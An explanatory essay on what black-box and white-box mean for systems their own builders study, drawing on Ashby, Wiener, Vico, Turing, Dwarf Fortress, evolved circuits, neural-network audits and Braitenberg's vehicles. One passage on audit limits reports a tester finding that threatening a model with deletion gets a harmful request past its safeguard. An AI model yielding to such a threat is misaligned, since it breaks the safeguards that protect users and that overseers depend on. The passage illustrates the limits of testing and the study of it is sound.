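# Black-box and white-box approaches to understanding a system one has built oneself

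## What do "black box" and "white box" mean when the investigator built the system?

A black box is a system that an investigator knows only through its inputs and outputs. A white box is a system whose internal parts the investigator can examine. The modern use of "black box" goes back to radar work in the Second World War, and in the 1950s the term became part of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals. People who write programs or train neural networks often find their own products doing things they cannot explain. They can then run the system and watch it, open it and measure its parts, or go back to the plans. Both terms are harder to apply here than to somebody else's system, because a builder would seem to have nothing left to find out.

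In December 2015, for example, cats began to die in *Dwarf Fortress*, a computer game that simulates a colony of dwarves in great detail. *Cats dying for no reason* (FortunaDraken, 2015), a report on the game's public bug tracker, described two cats that had died covered in vomit, with no record of a fight. Other players suspected alcohol, although cats in the game are not supposed to drink it and FortunaDraken had confined the second cat to a food store that held no drink. Two days later another player wondered whether the cats were licking off drink that had spilled on them. Two days after that, someone found a tag for swallowed substances in the game's definition of how cats clean themselves. On 8 December Tarn Adams, who writes all the game's code, reduced the dose. He left the report open until players had tried the next version, because he was not sure he had found the only cause.

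Adams explained the steps in an interview for PC Gamer's *How cats get drunk in Dwarf Fortress*. He had just added taverns, where dwarves spill their mugs. Code he had written about eight years earlier to let creatures track blood around now put any liquid on the feet of whoever walked through it. Cats lick themselves clean, and on a whim he had made them swallow what they licked off. The program counted this as a full dose, so a cat-sized body took in a whole mug of beer. Adams had written all of these rules, but he had not thought of drunkenness when he wrote the one about licking. By the time Stack Overflow interviewed him for *700,000 lines of code, 20 years, and one developer* (2021), the program had reached 711,000 lines and he could no longer keep it all in his head.

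### The sealed box and the planned one

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, gave the problem its standard form in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). An engineer receives a sealed box with input terminals, to which he may apply any voltages or shocks he likes, and output terminals, which he may observe. He must deduce what he can about the contents. Ashby wrote that the problem sometimes arose literally, as when a secret and sealed bomb-sight went wrong and someone had to decide, without opening it, whether to send it for repair or scrap it. He saw the same problem in a doctor testing a patient whose brain damage has impaired speech, and in a child who works a door handle without seeing the latch. In each case the raw material is a time-ordered record of inputs and outputs, which Ashby called the protocol.

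Ashby remarked that most experimenters treat the casing as a nuisance that delays finding out what is inside. He wanted to leave it on, at least temporarily, because only then do experimenters ask which properties of the contents they can discover and which are "fundamentally not discoverable". Leaving the casing on is a choice of method that someone who already knows the contents can also make.

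The American mathematician Norbert Wiener defined both terms in a footnote to the 1961 edition of *Cybernetics* (1948). His black box is an apparatus that performs a definite operation on the present and past of its input voltage, through a structure we do not necessarily know. His white box is a similar network whose builder followed a definite structural plan to secure a relation between input and output chosen beforehand. Wiener wanted to combine white boxes, as known components, until together they behaved like the unknown box. He admitted that usage of the two terms was "not very well determined", and *Building the Black Box*, Petrick's history of the idea, describes how widely cyberneticians differed over that usage in the 1950s and 1960s.

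Wiener's notion of a white box is stricter than the one in common use today. It requires that somebody built the system to a plan aimed at the behaviour in question, so being able to see the parts is not enough. By that standard, Adams's game is a white box for the things he designed it to do but not for the drunken cats, because he planned each rule without planning what the rules would do together.

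### Access, construction knowledge and functional understanding

Much of the confusion about "black box" and "white box" comes from conflating access, construction knowledge and functional understanding. Access is what an investigator may see or manipulate. Construction knowledge is what the builder knows about how the system was made: its plan, code and parts and, if the system learns, its training data and procedure. Functional understanding is knowing what the system and its parts do, well enough to predict how the system will behave given new inputs or after a change.

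Adding some people to Ashby's bomb-sight example shows that someone can have access to a system, knowledge of how it was made, or an understanding of its behaviour without having the other two. A mechanic with a screwdriver and no drawings opens the case and sees every gear, but perhaps has no idea what the gears compute. The designer is in another city with the drawings but without the instrument. She knows how her firm made it, but she cannot tell from the drawings how this particular sight, with its unknown fault, will behave. An armourer who has tested dozens of such sights through their terminals can tell that the correction for wind has failed and that the bombs will fall to one side. He has never looked inside one or read a drawing, and his understanding is limited to roughly what he has tested.

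### What is inside a neural network

The same distinctions apply to neural networks, but the way people make these networks adds a complication. A neural network is a program that does arithmetic on lists of numbers. Its units sit in layers, which *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) describes as an input layer, an output layer and one or many "hidden" layers in between. In the usual design, each unit takes numbers from the units before it, multiplies each number by a weight, adds the products and applies a simple fixed rule to the sum. The result is the unit's activation.

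A unit with two inputs might have weights of 2 and −1 and a rule that turns negative sums into zero. With inputs of 3 and 4, the sum is 2 × 3 − 1 × 4 = 2, so the activation is also 2. With inputs of 1 and 4, the sum is −2, so the activation is 0. The activations change with the input, while the weights stay fixed after training. CFG's *Beyond the binary*, a policy paper on open models, accordingly describes weights as the numerical parameters that define a model's behaviour.

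Training, rather than a programmer, sets the weights. The network typically starts with random weights, runs on an example, and produces an output that the training program compares with the desired one. The program then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller, and repeats the process with more examples. If the unit above should have given 3, raising its first weight from 2 to 2.1 moves the result from 2 to 2.3. The program uses a set of slopes, called the gradient, to determine which way and how strongly to move each weight. Fine-tuning is further training of a network that has already been trained. A language model is a large network trained in this way to predict the next piece of a text.

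The builders of a network therefore know its layout, data and training rule, and can read every weight and activation. They chose the behaviour in advance, at least roughly, but they lack Wiener's structural plan for securing it, because the training procedure found the structure. This is why *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026) can apply the term "black-box" to systems that an organisation has typically trained for itself, since even experts struggle to inspect their learned logic meaningfully.

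A system may also be called a black box because its owner keeps it secret. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) credits the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin with distinguishing models that are too complex for anyone to understand from models that are opaque only to people whom the owner shuts out. For example, one tool that courts use to estimate the likelihood of reoffending is secret, although its documentation indicates that it is not especially complex. A model with openly released weights can be inspected but still be hard to understand. Anyone can download such weights from the internet, as the US telecommunications agency NTIA describes the practice, and inspect each number without learning anything about the training data or what the numbers do.

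Auditors of AI models have had to define these terms more exactly, because their access determines which tests they can run, but they do not agree on the definitions. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, define white-box access as full access to the system, including weights, activations, gradients and the ability to fine-tune. They classify documentation, source code and training data separately, as "outside-the-box" access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, also separate access to the model from information about it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, which concerns investigations after an accident, count the training data and the pipeline that produced the model as part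 of white-box access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) includes the training procedure and the source code but typically excludes the data.

Two "white-box" studies may thus rest on quite different evidence. Casper and colleagues' distinction is the most useful one for a builder, because their outside-the-box category is close to construction knowledge. The inside of an ordinary program is its source code, but much of a neural network's code describes the training, and the inside consists of weights and activations. Black-box study uses only the inputs one gives and the outputs one records, while white-box study uses the system's internal parts, whatever those are. A builder can do either, and brings construction knowledge to both unless somebody takes steps to exclude it.

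### Can an artefact be a black box at all?

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence research, thought the term "black box" did not fit computers. "Neither machines nor programs are black boxes", they wrote in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, a lecture published in 1976, because people design them and can look inside. Newell and Simon thought this saved work. If a program for proving theorems fails because the number of possible steps grows too fast for it to search, a few runs and a look at the program reveal the flaw, so nobody has to build 100 copies and collect statistics. They accepted that builders may not know beforehand what they will find, and on the same page they call every new program an experiment and the phenomena surrounding computers "deep and obscure". But they thought builders could look inside the program when a result surprised them.

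Ashby had come to the opposite view, that real objects "are in fact all Black Boxes". He thought we delude ourselves when we believe we can see every link between a bicycle's pedal and its wheel, because the ultimate links are the forces between atoms that hold the metal together, and we see nothing of these. A child can learn to ride knowing only that pressure on the pedals makes the wheels go round.

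Looking inside a system always stops at some level, below which one relies on parts known only by their behaviour. But if that makes everything a black box, the term no longer separates a sealed bomb-sight from an open one, and a rider whose chain has come off will learn more from one glance than from any amount of pedalling. The theorem prover suits Newell and Simon's case because people can read its instructions, and the flaw lies at that level. In *Dwarf Fortress*, Adams could read each rule, but the trouble came from how several of them combined. Opening a trained network yields numbers that nobody wrote to be read. Being able to open a machine therefore doesn't guarantee that the parts one sees are the right ones for the question.

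### Reasons to leave the casing on

A builder who can look inside a system may still have good reason not to for a time, such as to test a method of investigation. When a technique produces a neat account of how a brain or an unfamiliar model works, researchers usually have no independent way to check it. With a machine whose mechanism is on record, they can withhold the plan, apply the technique, and compare the result with the known mechanism, which serves as ground truth. Failure on such a machine is strong evidence against the method, but success is weaker evidence in its favor because the machine may be far simpler than the systems the method is meant for.

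Treating the system as a black box can also expose what the design missed, because tests that follow the builder's plan tend to cover only what the builder thought of. The player who guessed right about the cats started from their behaviour. Charnock and colleagues expect outside evaluators to help expose developers' blind spots, although they would give those evaluators more information. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, outside tests also produce results that are faithful to how the system would behave in practice.

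Casper and colleagues point out that an AI system accepts too many possible inputs for anyone to build a complete picture of it from black-box tests, so evaluators rely on rules of thumb about which inputs matter and can miss failures outside the usual test sets. Finding a failure also doesn't explain it. In an example from *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a tester discovers that threatening a model with deletion gets a harmful request past its safeguard, but still doesn't know why the safeguard failed or which components were responsible.

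The question of how much behaviour can reveal matters in practice because outsiders can seldom observe anything else. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls black-box access typical of most current third-party evaluations. When a system is fully known, one can see exactly what an outside observer misses, and Ashby worked through such a case on paper. In his example, a part A shows a certain behaviour, B, only when the input is α and a second part, Z, is in state y. Z is in state y only if the input was μ one step earlier.

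An observer who can see Z reports that B appears whenever the input is α and Z is at y, so the present state accounts for everything. An observer who cannot see Z finds that α is sometimes followed by B and sometimes not. Looking one step further back, he notices that B appears whenever, and only when, μ comes before α. He can now predict B as reliably as his colleague, but he will insist that the system has a memory, and his colleague will deny it. Ashby, who had specified the whole mechanism himself, declined to take sides because he held that the two were talking about different systems, one that includes Z and one that leaves it out.

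## Why can a builder fail to understand what was built?

People have long thought that we understand best what we have made. Giambattista Vico gave the idea its classic form in a treatise of 1710. He held that *verum*, the true, and *factum*, the made, are interchangeable, which philosophers now call the verum-factum principle. Daboin's *Vico on the Meaning and Nature of Scientific Cognition* follows the Vico scholar Donald Verene in reading "true" here as roughly "intelligible to its maker". Vico was arguing against Descartes, who had made clear and distinct ideas the test of truth. Vico thought that a person knows a thing by making it, because the maker also sets up its causes.

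The idea still has followers. Esposito's *Vico and the Maker's Knowledge Tradition* begins with the first bacterial cell to run on a synthetic genome, which the J. Craig Venter Institute announced in 2010. Its makers wrote a coded sentence into the DNA: "What I cannot build, I cannot understand." They took it from the physicist Richard Feynman, who left a version of it on his blackboard when he died. The sentence means that building is necessary for understanding, which is consistent with a builder failing to understand his own machine. Under Vico's principle, making a thing is also sufficient for understanding it, and a builder who doesn't understand his machine is a problem for that claim.

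Vico thought that makers understand a thing completely only if they also made its elements. He wrote that God understands things completely because God contains and arranges all their elements, whereas humans see most things from the outside. Humans come closest to God's position in mathematics, where they make up the points, lines and numbers themselves. A watchmaker did not make the brass, so by Vico's standard he would not understand a watch completely. Software seems to come closer to meeting that standard, because a program, much like geometry, consists of definitions that somebody wrote down. Tarn Adams still did not foresee that cats in *Dwarf Fortress* would get drunk, even though he wrote every rule in the game.

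In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing explained how builders can fail to understand their own machines. He was replying to the objection that a machine can never surprise the people who program it. Turing wrote that machines often surprised him, mostly because he had worked out what to expect of them in a hurry and taken risks. He blamed the objection on the assumption that a mind presented with a fact at once grasps all its consequences, a fallacy to which he thought philosophers and mathematicians were especially prone. Geometry shows why the assumption is wrong, since Euclid's axioms fit on a page and people were still proving new theorems from them two thousand years later.

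In his later work Vico applied his principle to history, reasoning that human beings made the civil world and can therefore understand it. The historian Perez Zagorin objected in the 1980s that this gives historians no advantage over scientists, and that the ambiguities of language may even put them at a disadvantage. Esposito replies that Vico wanted to understand how human ideas and institutions develop, which is different from the knowledge a modern historian seeks. Zagorin's objection still applies to engineering, because hundreds of people can write a program together without any of them knowing all of it.

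### What Ashby's argument assumes

In his *Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby considered a builder who studies several boxes one at a time, until he has a complete rule for each that gives its next state for every present state and input. The builder then connects the boxes in a known pattern. Ashby showed that the behaviour of the whole is then determinate and predictable. The assembly has no emergent properties, by which he meant properties that nobody could have predicted from knowledge of the parts and their couplings.

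Ashby argued that the usual examples of emergence draw on very little knowledge of the parts. Ammonia and hydrogen chloride are both gases yet form a solid when mixed, and sugar is sweet although carbon, hydrogen and oxygen have practically no taste. But that ammonia is a gas is only one fact about it. A proper study of the molecule would cover every combination of electrical and mechanical forces that can act on it, and every state it can take up. Anyone who knew this much about both substances could predict the solid.

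The argument is sound, but its conditions are hard for a builder to meet. He must know how each part responds to every input the other parts might give it, including untested ones. He must also know every connection between the parts, and the parts must affect each other only through those connections. Each part must always go to the same next state from a given state and input. Finally, somebody has to work out the prediction, and Ashby's claim that one "can" predict the whole leaves open how long that takes.

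Ashby's example of rubber shows how easily people fall short of the requirement about inputs. For years physical chemists looked in the single molecule for whatever made it contract, but the contraction depends on neighbouring molecules. A molecule stretched and released on its own does nothing. In rubber, many molecules jostle one another into shorter lengths, much as people on a crowded beach push a taut rope out of line until its ends draw together.

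Elsewhere in the book Ashby sets a puzzle in which the builder has complete knowledge but hasn't worked out what follows from it. A man writes that he has bought a house with two ghostly noises, a Singing and a Laughter, and has found by testing exactly what governs them. The Singing stays on or off unless the organ played during the last minute without any Laughter, in which case it switches. The Laughter does what the Singing did a minute earlier if incense was burning, and the opposite if not. Both noises are sounding as he writes, and he wants to know how to silence the house and keep it silent.

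He should play the organ and burn no incense for two minutes. After the first minute the Laughter stops, because the Singing was sounding and there was no incense. After the second the Singing stops too, because the organ was played without Laughter, and the Laughter stays off for the same reason it stopped. From then on he should leave the organ alone and keep incense burning, so that the Singing stays silent and the Laughter copies it. The man knew every rule of his house but had no idea what to do with it, although he could have worked it out with a pencil in a few minutes.

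### Too many steps to follow

Two noises, each either sounding or silent, have only four combinations. Each further part that can be on or off doubles the number, and 300 such parts have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ joint states, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Ashby insisted that his theorems hold for systems of any size, although a system's size may keep anyone from applying them to it. He therefore called a system "very large" only relative to an observer with given resources, when it "beats him by its richness and complexity". By this definition, an ordinary volume of gas was very large for the nineteenth-century physicist who wanted to follow its particles with Newton's laws.

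Many writers on computing describe this predicament with the philosopher Paul Humphreys's term "epistemic opacity". In *The Philosophical Novelty of Computer Simulation Methods* (2009), he calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all the elements of it that bear on whether to trust the result. The process is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. A meteorologist may have written every equation in a weather simulation and still be unable to follow how it calculates tomorrow's rain from this morning's measurements. A computer that does a billion operations a second does 3.6 trillion in an hour, and a person checking one operation a second, day and night, would need about 114,000 years to check them all.

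Being unable to follow every step should worry a builder only to the extent that the steps are relevant to what the builder wants to know. A payroll program performs more additions than its author could check, but nobody thinks the author fails to understand it, because nobody's questions about it depend on the individual additions. Ashby made a similar point about star clusters with 20,000 members. A beginner asks for the path of every star, but would get volumes of numerical tables he did not want. He really wants to know whether the cluster will contract into a ball or spread out into a disc, and physicists had found ways to answer such questions without computing the paths. Being unable to follow every step is therefore a serious obstacle only when the builder cannot make do with a simpler question that can be answered.

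### Wrong guesses about one's own code

Programmers also misjudge programs of modest size. The computer scientist Donald Knuth and about a dozen students and people from the software industry spent the summer of 1970 examining programs in FORTRAN, a language for scientific calculation. *An empirical study of FORTRAN programs* (Knuth, 1971) describes their attempt to find out what programmers "really do". They mainly used profiles, which are tables of how often the machine carries out each statement in a typical run. They found that less than 4 per cent of a program generally accounted for more than half of its running time.

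Programmers later turned this into a rule that a program spends 90 per cent of its time in 10 per cent of its code. Jones (2004), in *Re: 90/10 rule... source?*, a post to a forum on compilers, suspected that the rule was an urban legend. He found a figure of 90 per cent in one of Knuth's examples, but many of the others were around 50 and a few around 70. Running time is still concentrated in a small part of the code, though less than the rule claims, because nested loops multiply the number of times a line runs. Suppose a program has 1,000 lines, and one of them sits inside two nested loops that each repeat 1,000 times. The machine runs that line a million times and each of the other 999 perhaps once.

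Knuth reported in *Structured Programming with go to Statements* (1974) that programmers who used measuring tools had universally found that their intuitive guesses about where a program spends its time were wrong. The remark comes just after his famous warning against "premature optimization", in which he complained that programmers waste enormous amounts of time worrying about the speed of parts that hardly affect the total running time. Skarupke (2025), in *Revisiting Knuth's "Premature Optimization" Paper*, thinks people always quote the warning wrongly because they ignore its context.

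Newcomer's *Profiling for Performance* describes a compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine instructions. A profile showed that it spent 30 per cent of its time copying text from one storage area to another, and then to a third that held a printed listing, even when the user had switched the listing off. Translation is the hard part of a compiler to write, while copying takes a line or two, so the programmers probably had little reason to think about the copying again. But programmers can't tell how often a line will run from how hard it was to write.

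This evidence is the testimony of experienced practitioners. Neither Knuth nor Newcomer recorded programmers' guesses beforehand and scored them, so how often programmers guess wrong is unclear. Whatever the rate, the remedy is the same, and it takes little effort because the program's author already has the source code and the machine and needs only to count.

### Behaviour that depends on the users

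Counting requires a typical run, and the builder of a new kind of system may not know what a typical run will be. Herbert Simon described such a case in *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969). Time-sharing computers, which came into use in the 1960s, served many people at separate terminals by switching between their jobs so fast that each person seemed to have the machine to himself. The designers had only fragments of theory to guide them. Most early designs had serious deficiencies, and most predictions of their performance were, in Simon's words, "startlingly inaccurate". The designers had to build the systems, watch them in use and improve them in stages. Simon accepted that theory might in principle have made these experiments unnecessary, but he knew nobody close to the work who had very specific ideas about how.

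Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, helps explain why response times were so hard to predict. In the simplest model, jobs arrive at random and vary in length. If a job takes an average of S seconds when the machine is free, and the machine is busy for a fraction ρ of the time, the average time from request to answer is S/(1 − ρ). With S equal to one second, the average is 2 seconds at 50 per cent load, 10 seconds at 90 per cent and 20 seconds at 95 per cent. A designer who expected 90 per cent load and got 95 had made only a small error, but his users waited twice as long as he had promised. Some users would then come back at night and others would combine their work into larger jobs, which changed the load again.

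In Ashby's terms, the users are parts of the coupled system, and nobody had a complete rule for their behavior. A designer who understood the hardware perfectly and had unlimited time to calculate would still not have fully understood the system. Simon illustrated the general point with an ant on a beach, whose winding path owes more to the shape of the sand than to any complexity in the ant. Valentino Braitenberg's imaginary vehicles have only a few wires between sensors and motors, yet they behave in surprisingly elaborate ways for much the same reason.

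Simon's example of time-sharing systems is hard to reconcile with the view he later took with Newell, that builders can look inside a program when it surprises them. The trouble with an overloaded time-sharing system may come from a reasonable program combined with the demands forty people happen to make at the same time, so looking inside the program may not reveal the cause.

### Machines that come out of a search

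All of these builders at least knew why each part was there, but Turing expected that the makers of learning machines would not. In the same 1950 paper, he proposed writing a simple program to imitate a child's mind and then educating it, instead of writing a more complex one to imitate an adult's. He compared this process to evolution, with the structure of the child machine corresponding to hereditary material, changes in it to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection.

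Turing wrote in 1950 that the teacher of a learning machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", although still able to predict the pupil's behaviour to some extent. In ordinary computing, he noted, one tries to have a clear mental picture of the machine's state at each moment. His remark was mostly a forecast, because he had taught a child machine of his own only a few things, by a method he considered too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

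Adrian Thompson, of the University of Sussex, provided confirmation in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1996). He used a 10-by-10 corner of a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose small logic cells have their functions and connections set by a string of bits. Configuring that corner took 1,800 bits. The circuit had to distinguish two tones, square waves of 1 and 10 kilohertz, by holding its output at 5 volts for one and at zero for the other. Thompson did not provide a clock, the regular pulse an engineer would normally use to time the input, although each cell responds in a few billionths of a second and a cycle of the input lasts about 100,000 times as long.

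The search began with 50 random strings of bits. A computer loaded each one into the chip, fed the circuit five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and scored it by how well its output separated them. The computer then produced 50 new strings, mostly by recombining the better ones and flipping a few bits at random, and tested those. Thompson ran the search for 5,000 generations, which amounts to 250,000 five-second tests, or about two weeks of testing. In that time it could try only a tiny fraction of the possible strings, whose number has 542 digits, but by the end it had found a circuit that separated the tones.

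Thompson then held cells at constant values to find out which mattered, and fewer than 40 of the 100 did. A few of those had no path to the output in the wiring that the bits specified, yet the circuit worked less well when he held them constant. He thought they might be acting through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. When he loaded the same design into another region of the same chip, performance dropped, and the search needed about 100 more generations to restore it. In 1999, Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell published an analysis that explained some of the circuit's workings but not others.

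The 1,800 bits would fit on a single page, so size did not make the circuit hard to understand. Chip designers ordinarily treat a cell as either on or off, and they use a clock so that the circuit does not read a cell's value while it is still changing. These rules make the parts behave as the textbook requires. The search did not have to follow them and kept whatever raised the score, including physical effects that the chip's designers had meant people to ignore. Ashby's argument does not apply to the circuit as the bits describe it, because the cells also influenced each other through routes other than the known connections.

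A trained neural network also comes from a search, since its makers write the training procedure and the procedure finds the weights. In other respects it is almost the opposite of Thompson's circuit. A network is arithmetic, so people can copy the weights to another computer and get the same behaviour, apart from small differences in rounding. The rule for each unit is known for every possible input. The weights record all the connections, and units don't affect each other through the power supply. A trained network meets Ashby's conditions about as well as any machine does, and his conclusion holds. One can predict the output for a given input exactly by doing the arithmetic, which is the same as running the network.

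The makers lack functional understanding. They often cannot predict how the network will handle an unfamiliar kind of input, or tell which weights to alter to change one behavior without affecting the rest. Size makes this worse. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion weights, which would take about 5,500 years to read at one per second. Even after reading them all, a person would have only a list of numbers. Writing the weights by hand does not guarantee understanding either, because a hand-built network can contain bugs.

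### What more computing would cure

More work of an ordinary kind would have helped several of these builders. The owner of the haunted house needed a pencil, and the compiler's developers needed a profile. A faster computer would give the meteorologist her forecast sooner and let her rerun the model with one assumption changed. That may tell her what she wants to know, even though she still cannot follow the steps. The designers of time-sharing systems needed facts about their users, which they could not get until they had users. Thompson needed measurements of effects that the chip's wiring diagram leaves out.

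The makers of a trained network have the facts and computing power to predict any single output, but they need a shorter description that is still correct. Ashby illustrated this with a five-state machine in which *a* leads to *e*, *b* stays at *b*, *c* leads to *a*, *d* leads to *b*, and *e* stays at *e*. Suppose an observer cannot tell *a* from *d*, or *b* from *e*. He sees only three states, K (*a* or *d*), L (*c*) and M (*b* or *e*). K always leads to M, L leads to K, and M stays at M, so he can predict every change he sees without knowing everything about the machine.

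Another observer lumps *a*, *b* and *c* together as P, and *d* and *e* as Q. He finds that P is sometimes followed by Q and sometimes by P again, depending on whether the machine was in *a*, *b* or *c*, which he does not distinguish. If he starts the machine from P a thousand more times, he'll have a better estimate of how often each happens, but he still won't have a rule for predicting which comes next. To find one, he has to group the states differently.

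A computer can quickly test a proposed grouping of a small machine's states by checking whether all the states in each group lead to the same group. Finding a good grouping by brute force is harder because the number of possibilities grows so quickly. Five states can be grouped in 52 ways, ten in 115,975, and twenty in more than 50 trillion. More computing therefore helps mainly once somebody has an idea of what to look for.

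There may also be no useful simpler description to find. If a machine steps through five states in a ring, the only groupings that give a reliable rule are the full list of five and a single group containing them all. Ashby remarked that an observer who uses the single group can say of the machine only that "it persists". Engineers seldom have this problem with things they have planned. A bridge builder can take girders as his units and ignore atoms because, as Ashby put it, the nature of girders happens to permit it, and the builder chose girders partly for that reason. A designer who works from a simple description tends to build a machine that fits it, at least for the behaviour he had in mind. Training, however, rewards a network for its outputs and ordinarily doesn't require that a short, accurate account of its workings exist.

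## Can a known machine be studied as if it were unknown?

The Italian neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg invented machines that do have a short, accurate description, and asked what a stranger would make of them. His book *Vehicles: Experiments in Synthetic Psychology* (1984) presents 14. The simplest are small carts with sensors at the front, motors at the back and wires connecting them. Braitenberg asked his readers to look at the machines as if they were animals. He expected people to describe them in psychological terms, even though "there is nothing in these vehicles that we have not put in ourselves", a line the University of Sussex quotes in its teaching notes.

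### Fear and aggression from two wires

In Braitenberg's second vehicle, two light sensors drive two wheels, and more light makes a wheel run faster. Version 2a has straight wires, so each sensor drives the wheel on its own side. Version 2b has crossed wires. Let s_L and s_R be the readings of the left and right sensors, v_L and v_R the speeds of the wheels, v₀ their speed in the dark, and k the strength of the wires. Then:

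- straight wires (2a): v_L = v₀ + k·s_L and v_R = v₀ + k·s_R
- crossed wires (2b): v_L = v₀ + k·s_R and v_R = v₀ + k·s_L

When one wheel runs faster than the other, the vehicle turns towards the slower one. If the wheels are a distance d apart, the turning rate is (v_R − v_L)/d, and a positive value means a left turn. *Rapid threat assessment in the Drosophila thermosensory system* uses nearly the same equations to model how a fruit fly steers through warm and cool places. The model fly differs in that it can have both kinds of wire at once and its motors are slightly erratic.

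Suppose a lamp stands ahead and to the left, so that the left sensor reads 0.8 and the right one 0.4. Let v₀ be 5 centimetres per second, k be 10 and d be 10 centimetres. With straight wires, the left wheel runs at 5 + 10 × 0.8 = 13 centimetres per second and the right wheel at 5 + 10 × 0.4 = 9. The turning rate is (9 − 13)/10 = −0.4 radians per second, or about 23 degrees per second to the right, away from the lamp. With crossed wires, the wheel speeds swap and the vehicle turns left, towards the lamp, at the same rate. Both vehicles move forward at an average of 11 centimetres per second, more than twice their speed in the dark.

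Vehicle 2a therefore drives quickly out of bright places and slows down in dark ones. Vehicle 2b drives toward the lamp, speeding up as it gets closer, until it hits the lamp. Braitenberg called 2a a coward and 2b aggressive.

People use such words because they help predict what the vehicle will do. "It is afraid of light" replaces two equations and the geometry of every possible lamp position, and anyone who thinks of the vehicle this way will usually predict its movements correctly. But fear is not one of its parts. Motz and colleagues make the same point about "love" as a description of two similar vehicles. The description gives the wrong prediction when the lamp stands exactly in front of 2a. Someone who took the vehicle to be afraid would expect it to turn aside, but both sensors give the same reading, both wheels speed up equally, and the vehicle drives straight into the lamp.

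In the third vehicle, light slows the motors. Its wires are straight, and both wheels run at 15 in the dark. With the same lamp, the left wheel runs at 15 − 8 = 7 and the right wheel at 15 − 4 = 11. The vehicle turns towards the lamp at 23 degrees per second, the same rate as the aggressive one, but it slows as it approaches and comes to rest facing the light. Braitenberg wrote that this vehicle loves the source. An observer who recorded only which way the vehicles turned could not distinguish this one from the aggressive one, or tell whether a vehicle's wires were straight or crossed.

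### Uphill analysis and downhill invention

Braitenberg called the general lesson he drew from his vehicles the "law of uphill analysis and downhill invention". Swarthmore College's *Lab 4* (2007), a cognitive science exercise, reproduces the main passage. Braitenberg wrote that it is easy to observe everything such machines do, even when they do more than their builder planned, but much more difficult to guess their structure from their behaviour. He added that nobody can determine the exact mechanism without opening the box, because many different mechanisms behave identically, and that people who analyse a mechanism tend to overestimate its complexity. He compared analysis to induction, which requires searching for the way, and invention to deduction, which follows a straight path.

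The book's evidence consists of thought experiments. Shalizi notes in a review that all of the vehicles could be built, and that people had built some very similar devices as early as the 1940s and 1950s. In *Braitenberg Creatures*, Hogg, Martin and Resnick (1991) described 12 creatures they had made from Lego bricks with simple circuits inside. *Planet Braitenberg* (Smart, 2020) presents software that runs such vehicles in a three-dimensional virtual world. These projects confirm that simple wiring can produce complicated behaviour and that inventing such machines is fairly easy. They don't show that analysis is hard, because the people who described the behaviour already knew the wiring.

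Testing that part of the law requires showing the machines to people who don't know how they work and recording what those people conclude. In the Swarthmore exercise, students do this on a small scale, each showing three people a simulation of three robots. All three robots run a variant of vehicle 2b, and two have light bulbs on their backs. The observers watch for at least five minutes and describe what the robots are doing, and the student notes whether they imagine more elaborate controls than the robots have. This is a sensible test of Braitenberg's claim about complexity, but the assignment includes no results.

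Carbajal, Assaf and Benker (2011), in *Promoting scientific thinking with robots*, came closer to testing how hard analysis is. They gave mechatronics students a robot that behaved like Braitenberg's third vehicle and told them to treat it as an alien creature. The students had to model its internal workings and produce a hypothesis they could check by experiment. When time ran short, the teachers explained the controller. This fits the law, but it is weak evidence, since lessons run out of time for many reasons.

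The law is also less general than it sounds, because how hard the analysis is depends on what the analyst already knows. Suppose the analyst knows that a vehicle has two light sensors and two wheels, and that each wheel's speed is a fixed number plus a multiple of each reading. Three tests are then enough to work out the wiring. With both sensors covered, the wheels of vehicle 2b run at 5 and 5. With a reading of 1 on the left sensor alone, they run at 5 and 15, so the left sensor drives the right wheel with a strength of 10. The same test on the right sensor shows how it is connected. Most of the difficulty for Braitenberg's analyst comes from not knowing what kind of machine it is.

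Braitenberg's comparison is also a little unfair to analysis. His inventor can build anything that turns out to be interesting and name the behaviour afterwards, whereas his analyst has to explain a particular machine. Inventing a machine that behaves as somebody else has specified can be hard too. Smart quotes two other researchers who point out that even a successful invention is only a candidate explanation of the original, which may work on different principles. Chialvo (2008), in *Emergent complexity*, shares Braitenberg's aims but does not want to restrict the study of the brain to systems with two sensors, two motors and a few neurons.

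### Children explain a robot

One of the more detailed records of people explaining simple robots is Levy and Mioduser's (2007) *Does it "want" or "was it programmed to..."?*, a study of three boys and three girls aged between five and a half and six and a quarter. They were picked at random from 60 children at an Israeli school. Each child spent five sessions of 30 to 45 minutes, about a week apart, with an adult and a Lego robot. In some tasks the child programmed the robot by dragging icons for conditions and actions onto a board. In others the child watched the robot follow rules that the researchers had chosen, and explained what it was doing without knowing the program.

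In the easiest explanation task, the robot followed a flashlight out of a dark cave, and a single rule linking a condition to an action, "if there is light, go forward", was enough to explain its behavior. In the next, the robot "guarded" an island of white paper on a dark rug. It went forward when its sensor was over white and turned when it was over dark, so it kept moving around the island's edge. Levy and Mioduser classed an explanation as technological if it referred to things like sensors, motors or the program, psychological if it referred to wishes, feelings or knowledge, and combined if it did both.

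Levy and Mioduser have records of five children for these two tasks. Without help, three of the five explained the cave robot in purely technological terms, and none explained the island guard that way. A girl they call Naomi said it "doesn't want to see the rug". Levy and Mioduser think children turn to wants and fears when a behaviour involves more rules than they can handle, because one intention sums up several rules. Purely psychological explanations became rarer in the later tasks, even though these were harder, and the researchers attribute this to the children's growing experience of programming.

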